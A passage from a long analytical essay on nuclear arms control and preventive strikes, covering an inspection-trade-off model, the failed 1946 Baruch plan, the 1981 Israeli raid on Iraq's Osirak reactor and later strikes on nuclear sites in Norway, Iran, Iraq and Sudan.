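Their model has two states. B decides in each round whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in a new weapon. A can offer B a better settlement in return for restraint, or take costly action, which might be an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. B will not cheat secretly if:

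δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of investing in the weapon for one round, and λ is the chance that the investment succeeds. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment. The right-hand side is therefore B's temptation to cheat. S is the surplus that the agreement creates compared with punishment. B loses it only if A discovers the cheating, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it, or because inspectors detect a failed attempt, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ makes next round's gains worth slightly less than this round's.

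Inspection must be thorough enough to keep the inspected state from cheating. If it is too thorough, however, the other state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspectors is therefore possible only if the minimum level of inspection that prevents cheating is no higher than the maximum at which the other state would still keep the agreement.

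A simplified version with one round and invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose that Veldia, the imaginary country from earlier sections, has agreed not to build a bomb. It would be 60 points better off than under an honest agreement if it built one undetected, and 40 points worse off if inspectors caught it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating brings an average gain of 10 points, so Veldia cheats. At 60 per cent, the expected gain and loss are both 24 points and cancel out, so the chance of detection must be at least 60 per cent to deter it.

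Veldia's rival values the agreement 20 points more than an attack without inside information. Perfect inspection would reveal enough about Veldia's defences to make an attack worth 50 points more, and weaker inspection would add proportionately less. At 40 per cent detection, the information is worth 20 points, so the rival is just willing to keep the peace. At 60 per cent, it is worth 30 points, and the rival attacks.

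| Chance of detecting a secret programme | Veldia's average gain from cheating | Rival's gain from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | 0 | Veldia cheats |
| 50% | +10 | +5 | Both break the agreement |
| 60% | 0 | +10 | Rival attacks |

No level of inspection satisfies both sides. If perfect inspection added only 25 points to the value of an attack, the rival would keep the peace at detection rates up to 80 per cent, so any rate between 60 and 80 per cent would satisfy both sides. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could make it as thorough as they liked, so an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

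Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix to their article that a state without an agreement will keep inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone knows it is arming. Soviet secrecy was therefore weak evidence about what the Soviet Union was hiding.

### How well does the model fit 1946?

The Soviet Union was a closed country whose rival had the only atomic bombs, and some Americans were openly arguing for a preventive war. The Authority's geologists would have had the right to return to any region, and their surveys would have helped an air force choose targets. American officials also worried about what inspectors might learn in the United States. A CIA report of 1951, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, said that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but carry a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

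An international inspector could in principle solve the problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had infiltrated the inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman point to Iraq in the 1990s, where the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Stalin had reason to expect similar spying from a body in which his opponents held most of the votes.

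Coe and Vaynman's model does not fit this case perfectly, because the American consultants had tried to reduce the inspection needed by making any national mine or enrichment plant illegal. Coe and Vaynman mention this kind of solution in a footnote about the 1920s and 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check. They say their model does not cover such bans, which sacrifice too much when the civilian use is valuable. In 1946 nuclear power had almost no civilian use to give up, so the consultants' idea was more promising than it would have been ten years later.

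The basic model also assumes that A only has to refrain from attacking, whereas in 1946 the United States had to give up a weapon it already possessed. The Soviet Union therefore had to trust American promises to disarm later and not to exploit what inspectors learned. That made an agreement harder to reach than the trade-off alone would suggest.

### Could a better offer have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They stress the American and Soviet governments' very different expectations, conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust. In their view, the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and continued only for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, as well as any information it could get about the American programme.

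Some historians doubt that Baruch's plan was ever a serious offer. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". His refusal to give up the veto clause, which did the United States little harm and annoyed friendly delegations, fits that reading. But he may have believed in the clause, and the consultants who designed most of the plan seem to have been sincere. The United States could also have hoped that the plan would succeed while preparing to benefit if it failed.

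In *American Prometheus* (2005), their biography of Oppenheimer, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin regard the episode as a lost opportunity for an honest attempt to prevent the arms race. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that an honest attempt would have succeeded. It is compatible with Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion, because a government can miss the chance to make an attempt even if the attempt would have failed.

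The missed opportunity may have come earlier, in 1944, when Bohr advised Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so the news would have changed little, but an official approach might have made the Americans look less hostile. It would also have come before the Soviet crash programme of August 1945. But Bohr had no scheme for verification, and Stalin would still have learned from Hiroshima how powerful the weapon was.

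If the United States had presented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report without Baruch's changes, there would have been less dispute over punishment and the veto. But the plan would still have required international ownership of mines and plants and a survey of Soviet territory, and it would still have set no date for American disarmament. These terms mattered most to Moscow.

A larger concession would have been for the United States to stop making bombs during the talks, or even to destroy the ones it had. This would have been less risky than Baruch implied when he spoke of suicide, because the United States had very few bombs and would still have had the factories and people to make more. It would also have tested Soviet intentions. But it was probably politically impossible, and Stalin could have welcomed it while secretly continuing his own programme.

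If Gromyko had accepted the plan, Truman would have had to ask Congress to put American atomic plants under international control, with Soviet citizens on the staff. It is far from certain that he would have tried, or that the Senate would have approved the treaty. By accepting, the Soviets could have learned a good deal about whether the American offer was sincere, but they would have had to open their territory if it was.

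None of these changes removes both main obstacles. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and the United States was reluctant to give up its own without proof that he could not get one. An agreement on the scale of Baruch's plan was therefore very unlikely in 1946. A narrower agreement, such as one that allowed inspection of declared plants but did not cover existing bombs, would have been easier to verify, but it would have confirmed the American monopoly that Stalin was trying to end. Such an agreement became acceptable to Moscow only after the Soviet Union had bombs too.

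### What came instead

Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and Stalin died in March. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), summarised by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible between enemies. The timing fits her argument, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union also both had their own bombs, which may have mattered more.

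In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed a United Nations agency that would collect fissile material from governments, store it and distribute it for peaceful use. This was a small part of what the Atomic Development Authority had been meant to do, and governments would keep their weapons and plants. The Soviet Union complained at first that the proposal did nothing about the bomb but later joined the negotiations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. It never became a large bank of nuclear material. Its main task in preventing proliferation became inspecting plants that governments owned, which the American consultants had thought hopeless.

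The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had worked out most of it together. They found it easier to agree than in 1946 because both would keep their bombs and both wanted to stop other countries, particularly West Germany, from getting them. The treaty obliged them to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but set no date, so the question that had divided Baruch and Gromyko remained unsettled.

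The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe helps to explain why inspectors could do this work. They compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors can watch the plants that make the material without seeing many military secrets, because civilian organisations often run those plants. Weapons work is small and quick, and a government can disguise it as ordinary explosives testing on any of its bases. IAEA inspectors therefore concentrate on the material.

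Partial controls have done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The consultants' view of inspection now looks too pessimistic, at least about the spread of weapons to new countries.

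It is hard to know how much of this the treaty and the inspectors achieved. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection or gave in to pressure from either country. The system also failed in some of the cases that mattered most. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and built weapons. Iraq ran a secret programme while a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

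The controls did even less to limit existing arsenals. In 1946 Baruch had offered to dispose of the first few nuclear weapons. There were more than 10,000 by 1959, and Williams counted 27,000 in 2005.

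## Did bombing the Osirak reactor delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel did not trust inspectors to keep Iraq from building a bomb. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. American and Israeli officials have often cited the raid as proof that a single air strike can hold back a nuclear programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, found "no evidence" of any delay and thought the attack might even have sped up the programme.

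### The reactor and the raid

Iraq had owned a small Soviet research reactor since 1968. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which Reiter says would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed to supply Osirak, a 70-megawatt reactor for testing materials, and a smaller one for training. Osirak's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons for making plutonium. But in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

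Israel spent years trying to stop the project. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, describes how Israel appealed privately to France, leaked information to the press, and then turned to sabotage and assassination. In April 1979 explosions hit the warehouse on the French coast where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Ramberg attributes the killing of three scientists to Israel, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. Iran bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage.

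That October, Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued for an air raid before his security cabinet. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and feared the political consequences of an attack. Begin prevailed, and the following June eight F-16s wrecked the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an account by the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents.

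Israel called the attack self-defence. According to Israel National News, the government said the reactor would have been ready within ten weeks to produce bombs of the size used on Hiroshima. It also said it had to act before the reactor started, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. A third reason may have been the Israeli election three weeks later, which Begin's party won.

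Even if the reactor had started on time, it would have needed months or years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, so the attack was preventive rather than preemptive. The UN Security Council condemned it on 19 June. The United States joined the condemnation and held back deliveries of F-16s for only a few months.

The raid gave rise to a policy called the Begin doctrine, which sources describe differently. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, says that Israel would not let a hostile neighbour build a nuclear reactor that threatened its survival. *The Begin Doctrine*, published in 2018 by the Israeli research institute INSS, describes a policy of denying a military nuclear capability to states that call for Israel's destruction. Under the second version, Osirak was a proper target only if it could have led to a bomb.

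The INSS article is by Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence. He points out that an attacker can safely destroy a reactor only before it starts up, and may lose that chance by waiting for better evidence of a weapons programme.

### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

Osirak's fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235, so it contained very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to add natural uranium to absorb neutrons. It could have put 15 to 20 extra uranium elements inside the core, a "blanket" of uranium around it, or both. It would then have had to remove the uranium and separate out the plutonium.

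Estimates of the yearly output vary widely. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment written two years after the raid and held by the National Security Archive, gives a figure of about 1 kg. Reiter reports that the Iraqis expected about 2 kg, the French about 4 kg and the Israelis about 8 kg. He says the most sophisticated kind of small bomb contains 5 kg of plutonium. Iraq might not have managed such a design, so the table also shows how long it would have taken to make 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

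| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months | 1 year |

Depending on which of these estimates is right, Iraq could have had its first 5 kg within a year of starting up the reactor or only after five years. Other estimates differed even more. The US Congressional Research Service thought one bomb would probably take 10 to 30 years. In what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid, published in 2004, Jeremy Tamsett assumed 25 kg a year, or 5 kg about every ten weeks.

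The CIA's figure is for a rebuilt Osirak running constantly at full power, with natural uranium only in the empty positions of the core. In the same assessment, the CIA says that a blanket might raise the output to as much as 10 kg a year, more than the Israeli estimate. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how Iraq would have used the reactor rather than about the reactor itself. The CIA also "strongly" believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing. If that is right, Iraq could have made plutonium secretly, but probably not at the higher rate.

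Iraq might also have used the reactor's fuel in a bomb. In the late 1970s France tried to switch Iraq to a new fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to only 7 per cent and was useless for a bomb. Iraq refused, and Caramel was not yet on the market, so France sent the original fuel, delivering about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1980. France also told the United States about secret precautions, and Shafaq News mentions irradiating the fuel in advance, which would have made it dangerous to handle. The raid left the uranium in Iraq, and in 1990 Saddam's scientists tried to make a bomb from it.

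### Would anyone have noticed?

The strongest argument against the raid is that Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium at Osirak without being caught. The contract allowed French technicians to stay until 1989, and they were already filing daily reports. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have run between visits.

Reiter cites an estimate that the plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool. Each rod was about a metre long and weighed up to 20 kg. The Iraqis would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core and falsify the records. The CIA also thought Iraq would probably have needed six core loads instead of three or four to keep the reactor running at full power, and that France could not have missed such a large order.

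Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told the US Congress after the raid that the inspections could have failed. He and other critics pointed out that Iraq had already kept inspectors out for several months after the Iranian air raid of 1980, saying the site was unsafe. Iraq had also imposed a wartime blackout in January 1981, and another could have made cameras useless. Iraq could have made plutonium between visits, since moving irradiated samples was fairly normal at a research reactor. The IAEA might not have been able to inspect the Italian-built "hot cells", the shielded rooms where Iraq could have separated plutonium.

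Reiter replies that foreign technicians would have been present when the inspectors were away, and that they worked near the hot cells and would have seen anyone taking uranium out of the reactor. Some French staff stayed after the Iranian raid and had access to the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it. Richter's critics also noted that he had never been assigned to Iraq and gave Congress no specific facts. That is a reason to be wary of his testimony, but it does not refute the objections.

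How suspicious 1,200 rod movements would have looked depends on how long they took. Over one year, they come to more than three a day, which would be hard to explain. Over five years, they come to four or five a week, which might have looked like ordinary research, but inspectors and technicians would also have had five years to notice something.

Relying on foreign technicians had its own risks. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that Iraqi troops poured into the site days after the war with Iran began. On 11 October 1980 the State Department cabled Paris to ask whether French officials were still at the site and had access to the fuel. Iraq could have expelled the technicians, but it would then have had to run an unfamiliar reactor on the fuel it had left.

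Reiter is confident that France would have stopped supplying fuel if it had detected cheating. The CIA was less sure of France's general resolve. In 1983 it expected France and Italy to demand tougher safeguards, but thought neither was likely to cut off all future nuclear dealings with Iraq, because both valued its oil and its business. But France had refused to sell Iraq the gas-graphite reactor, and after the raid it declined to rebuild Osirak even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. France's record suggests that it would have acted on clear evidence of a diversion, but perhaps not on a suspicion.

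Reiter is probably right that Osirak would not have produced a bomb while the French were there. It was a declared reactor with foreigners working inside it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, claimed in 1998 that his colleagues had expected to outwit the inspectors, but in 2003 he conceded that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor". The IAEA's failure to find Iraq's secret weapons programme later in the 1980s does not prove Richter right, because that work took place at sites Iraq had not declared, where inspectors did not go.

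### Did Iraq already have a weapons programme?

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both doubt that the raid did much good, but they disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons programme. Reiter writes that it did, and that Iraq planned to use plutonium from Osirak. In December 1979, by his account, Saddam directly ordered his scientists to break Iraq's treaty commitments and build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues from newer Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist".

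Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a programme. In an earlier article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer wrote that Iraq had not begun to act on Saddam's ambition for a bomb "in a serious or determined manner". She found that the nuclear effort was in a state of "drift" before the raid. Saddam had imprisoned two of his senior nuclear scientists, one of them the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. The programme set up after the raid, in September 1981, had its own organisation, staff and money, and a clear mandate from Saddam.

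There is good evidence that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before 1981. After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured thousands of hours of recordings of his meetings. According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents*, Hal Brands and David Palkki found that he had spoken of nuclear weapons as a key part of Iraqi strategy from 1978 until the raid. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors* (1981), recorded that October, after the raid, he explained why he had expected the attack and why he was pursuing nuclear weapons.

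The evidence of an organised programme before the raid is weaker. Reiter's source for the order of December 1979 is Hamza's memoir, and Hamza's reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who also defected, called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think Hamza had exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, former senior American officials, defended him.

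The witnesses on the other side had motives too. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) reports Jafar's claim that the quest for weapons began with the Israeli raid. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, admitted only to some "dabbling" before it. Both men had worked on the bomb, and it suited them to present the work as a response to an attack.

An American assessment written before the French fuel arrived, now in the National Security Archive, concluded that Iraq was interested in matching Israel's nuclear capabilities but "may not yet have a fixed plan". This fits the recordings and Braut-Hegghammer's account of a leader who wanted a bomb but had not yet organised the work. The document collections on the raid published by the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center are mainly American, so they contain more evidence about American concerns than about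 Saddam's orders.

### What Iraq did next

The Israeli bombs destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room but did little or no damage to much of the underground equipment. The CIA thought the French could rebuild Osirak in one to three years, but Iraq never got it back, mainly because France would not rebuild it. Iraq was left in much the same position as Veldia after it lost its imported plant, but Iraq then looked for a way to make fissile material without France.

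In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar back to the nuclear programme, which Jafar later ran. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression "without something to deter them with". Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that the IAEA could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Iraq also turned to the Soviet KGB, which taught it to disguise and disperse its factories and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

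By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, more than 17 times as many people and 25 times as much money. These numbers come from Hamza and Jafar, so they are better treated as a sign of great expansion than as a precise count. Reiter calls the growth "some 15-fold" in a footnote, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a tenfold increase.

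Iraq now concentrated on enriching uranium by two methods. Electromagnetic separation sorts uranium atoms of slightly different weights with powerful magnets. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. Iraq mined some uranium at home and imported more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and it obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany. In 1985 it also began planning a secret plutonium reactor, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies and had practically ended by 1988.

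Outsiders saw almost none of this. In June 1983, nearly two years after Saddam had set up the secret programme, the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Judged by how much other governments could see of Iraq's nuclear work before and after, the raid was clearly a failure.

The new method was slow as well as secret. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that year that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Albright thought it would have had enough for two by 1995.

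### Did the raid force Iraq onto a harder route?

According to Reiter, Tamsett defends the raid mainly by pointing to this slowness. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it could not overcome problems of supply, science and engineering. Iraq might otherwise have put the money and people it used for enrichment into secret plutonium reactors. Tamsett also argues that the attack drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder for it to buy.

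Reiter answers that the raid deprived Iraq of little plutonium. He says Tamsett's estimate of 25 kg a year is far above the others, and that the French would have cut off the fuel before Iraq had made much. He also doubts that Iraq would have started a secret reactor so soon without the raid. The secret reactor's designers were counting on pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the ruins of Osirak.

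He is less convincing about equipment. He finds it puzzling that the raid should have made suppliers more careful, since it revealed nothing new about Iraq's intentions. But soon after the attack, Saddam appealed for international help to get the Arabs nuclear weapons, and the CIA thought in its 1983 assessment that this had made Western suppliers more aware of the risk. Iraq still bought a great deal in the 1980s, so any effect was limited.

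Braut-Hegghammer accepts much of Tamsett's case, agreeing that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower route. But she thinks Iraq's greater determination mattered more, and that despite gross inefficiencies the country stood "on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. The official American inquiry after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), likewise found that the raid and the failure to replace the reactor had forced Iraq to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

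Forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, a harder route, delayed a bomb only if the plutonium route was really open. If Osirak had started up at the beginning of 1982 and nobody had noticed what Iraq was doing, it would have produced 5 kg of plutonium by August 1982 on the Israeli estimate, or by the end of 1986 on the CIA's. The centrifuges would have produced enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994, so the raid would have delayed Iraq in getting the material by roughly 6 to 12 years. On these assumptions, Ford's estimate that Israel gained at least five to ten years is reasonable.

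However, if the French or the IAEA would have caught Iraq early, Osirak would not have supplied a bomb even without the raid. A defender of the raid could say that it changed little, because Saddam might have turned to secret enrichment anyway. But Reiter thinks Saddam would probably have done so later and with less urgency, in which case the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

### Why Iraq had no bomb in 1991

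Iraq probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, though Tamsett takes its failure to build one as proof that the raid worked. Iraqi scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and they had not worked out how to make the bomb small enough for an aircraft or missile. They would have needed to solve these problems for a plutonium bomb too.

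Hamza claimed that without the raid Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990. For that to happen, a much smaller team with much less money would have had to solve these problems sooner than the expanded programme did. A supply of plutonium might have encouraged Saddam to put more people on the design, but there is no evidence from before 1981 that he was about to. As in the first version of the Veldia story, unfinished design work would have held up the bomb anyway. So even if Osirak would have escaped detection, the raid would have delayed a usable weapon by much less than it delayed the plutonium.

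The date is also weak evidence of the raid's effect because other events stopped the programme. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and then ordered a crash effort to make one bomb from the French uranium. Some UN inspectors thought Iraq could have had a device by mid-1991, but Reiter considers this too optimistic because Iraq had not built the centrifuges it needed. The 1991 bombing and the inspections that followed ended the work. If the programme was still a few years from a bomb, Iraq would have had none at that point whether the raid had slowed the programme, sped it up or made no difference.

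Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that even a modest delay was enough, because it lasted until the Gulf War and Saddam never got another chance. Yadlin similarly says the delay was much longer than any technical forecast would have suggested, because later events diverted Iraq's attention and resources. Buying time can be worthwhile even when nobody knows what will happen in the meantime. But this argument holds only if the raid caused a delay, and it relies on a war that Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. Ramberg thinks Iraq might have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

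## What does the wider record of strikes, carried out and called off, show?

Israel's raid on Osirak was one of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 that Kreps and Fuhrmann examined in *Attacking the Atom*. Few of the others clearly delayed a bomb. Some hit programmes that were far from producing one, and in 1991 the United States did not know about most of the important Iraqi sites. Governments also considered attacking the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea before those countries had tested a nuclear weapon, but decided against it each time.

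### Heavy water in Norway, 1942 to 1944

German scientists chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons in their experimental reactors. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach it in November 1942, but their gliders crashed. The following February, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had it working again within months. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in November 1943, which Fuhrmann says set production back by a few months. Early in 1944 the Germans tried to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

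Vemork was a chokepoint, and the Allies cut off its supply of heavy water after four operations over fifteen months. This may not have delayed a German bomb. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) argues that scientific and other errors would probably have kept Germany from building one in the time available. The German government had also decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project.

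The Allies did not know this, and the attacks were a sensible precaution given what they feared, although the bombing and the sinking killed Norwegian civilians. But Germany was like Veldia in the first version of the story, because even with the plant intact, the rest of its work was too far behind.

### Bushehr, 1984 to 1988

The next attacks on nuclear sites came in the war between Iran and Iraq. Israel had suggested to Iran in 1977 that they strike Iraq's nuclear sites together, but Iran had shown no interest. Iran carried out its own raid on Osirak days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, but the raid was ineffective.

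Iraq began bombing Bushehr, a nuclear power plant that Iran was building with West German help, in March 1984. It attacked the plant several more times, despite a resolution against such attacks that Iran had supported at the IAEA, and one raid in 1987 killed a West German nuclear official. Fuhrmann describes the raids as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so they are weak evidence of how well strikes work against a weapons programme. They mainly affected Iran's electricity supply. The West German builders never came back, and Russia connected the plant to the grid only in 2011. The damage at Bushehr did not prevent Iran from starting to buy enrichment technology secretly from Pakistani suppliers in the late 1980s.

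### What bombers and inspectors found in Iraq

During the Gulf War of January and February 1991, an American-led coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical sites. Reiter says the attacks generally hit their intended targets, while Fuhrmann says most of the bombs were unguided and many missed. Both can be right, because aircraft attacked important targets repeatedly. They kept returning to Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood, for about a month.

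GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that many of the claims made after the war for stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated or impossible to verify. But better bombs would not have helped much, because the coalition's list of nuclear targets was incomplete. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study that the US Air Force commissioned, the list contained two nuclear targets when the war began. Planners added others during the fighting, and inspectors later identified more than twenty sites. Reiter quotes the auditors' conclusion that the goal of eliminating Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical capabilities was "not even approximated by the air campaign".

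The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up these weapons and admit inspectors. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

| | What the bombing did in 1991 | What the inspectors did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | Began with two on the target list | Identified more than 20 |
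| Nuclear equipment | Heavily damaged some plants and missed others | Destroyed all known weapons-related equipment |
| Highly enriched uranium | Left it in Iraq | Removed it by early 1994 |
| Chemical weapons | Left large stocks intact | Supervised the destruction of the stocks they found |
| Biological weapons | Missed the main plant, Al Hakam | Had Al Hakam demolished in 1996 |

Inspectors could follow up clues, which bomber crews could not. In June 1991 a team chased trucks leaving a military site and photographed the large magnets Iraq had built to enrich uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired to drive them off. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi troops held the team in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, David Kay, who led both teams,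 told the US Senate that October that the nuclear side had involved about 20,000 workers, besides the scientists.

The inspectors also looked in more places than outside intelligence had identified. In 1996 the CIA counted 34 sites it suspected of links to Iraq's chemical weapons. GAO noted that UNSCOM had inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons, though not all of them necessarily held any.

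UNSCOM made slower progress on biological weapons. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, and the equipment there could plausibly have been used for either feed or weapons. Iraq did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995, after four years of inspections.

The results still heavily favour the inspectors, but the inspectors worked under unusual conditions. The coalition had just defeated Iraq, the United Nations would not lift its embargo until Iraq disarmed, and the United States kept threatening force. Ordinary IAEA inspectors had missed the secret programme in the 1980s. A country that has not lost a war is unlikely to let foreigners search its military bases, and Iraq had reason to complain that some inspectors were spying.

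By 1999 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had nuclear weapons, useful amounts of weapons material or any "practical capability" to make it, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. The American inquiry after the 2003 invasion agreed. According to Reiter, it found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme after 1991, destroyed its chemical weapons itself and ended its biological programme in 1995, largely to get the sanctions lifted. It also found that Saddam hoped to start again once the sanctions were gone, so nobody can say how long the inspectors' success would have lasted without further monitoring.

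### The strikes of 1993 and 1998, and the invasion

On 17 January 1993, while the inspectors were at work, the United States attacked Iraq again. It fired Tomahawk missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a plant connected with the uranium-separating magnets, to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections. The plant had survived the Gulf War largely intact. Fuhrmann credits the strike with significantly curtailing the magnet programme, while Reiter says the programme was dormant by then. The evidence supports Reiter's account better, since inspectors had exposed the magnets in 1991 and the later inquiry found no nuclear programme after that year.

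In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The stated purpose was to degrade Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but Fuhrmann finds only one target relevant to the nuclear programme, a plant that held machine tools for making centrifuges. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return until November 2002, so for four years other governments knew much less about a country they suspected of rearming.

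When inspectors returned to Iraq, they made more than 350 visits in two months. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, reported that the inspectors had access everywhere they asked to go and had found no weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded two months after the report appeared.

The advantage of overthrowing a government rather than bombing is that the attacker does not need to know where every plant is. But it still needs to know whether there is a programme to stop, and in 2003 Iraq had none. By January 2006, according to Reiter, the war had killed 2,205 American service members and Congress had set aside $207.5 billion for it. The invasion also made it easier, for a while, for dangerous equipment to spread. Reiter reports that looters took materials useful for making weapons from dozens of sites in the first weeks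 of the occupation.

### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The Clinton administration said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample, collected secretly near the factory, in which the CIA had found EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX.

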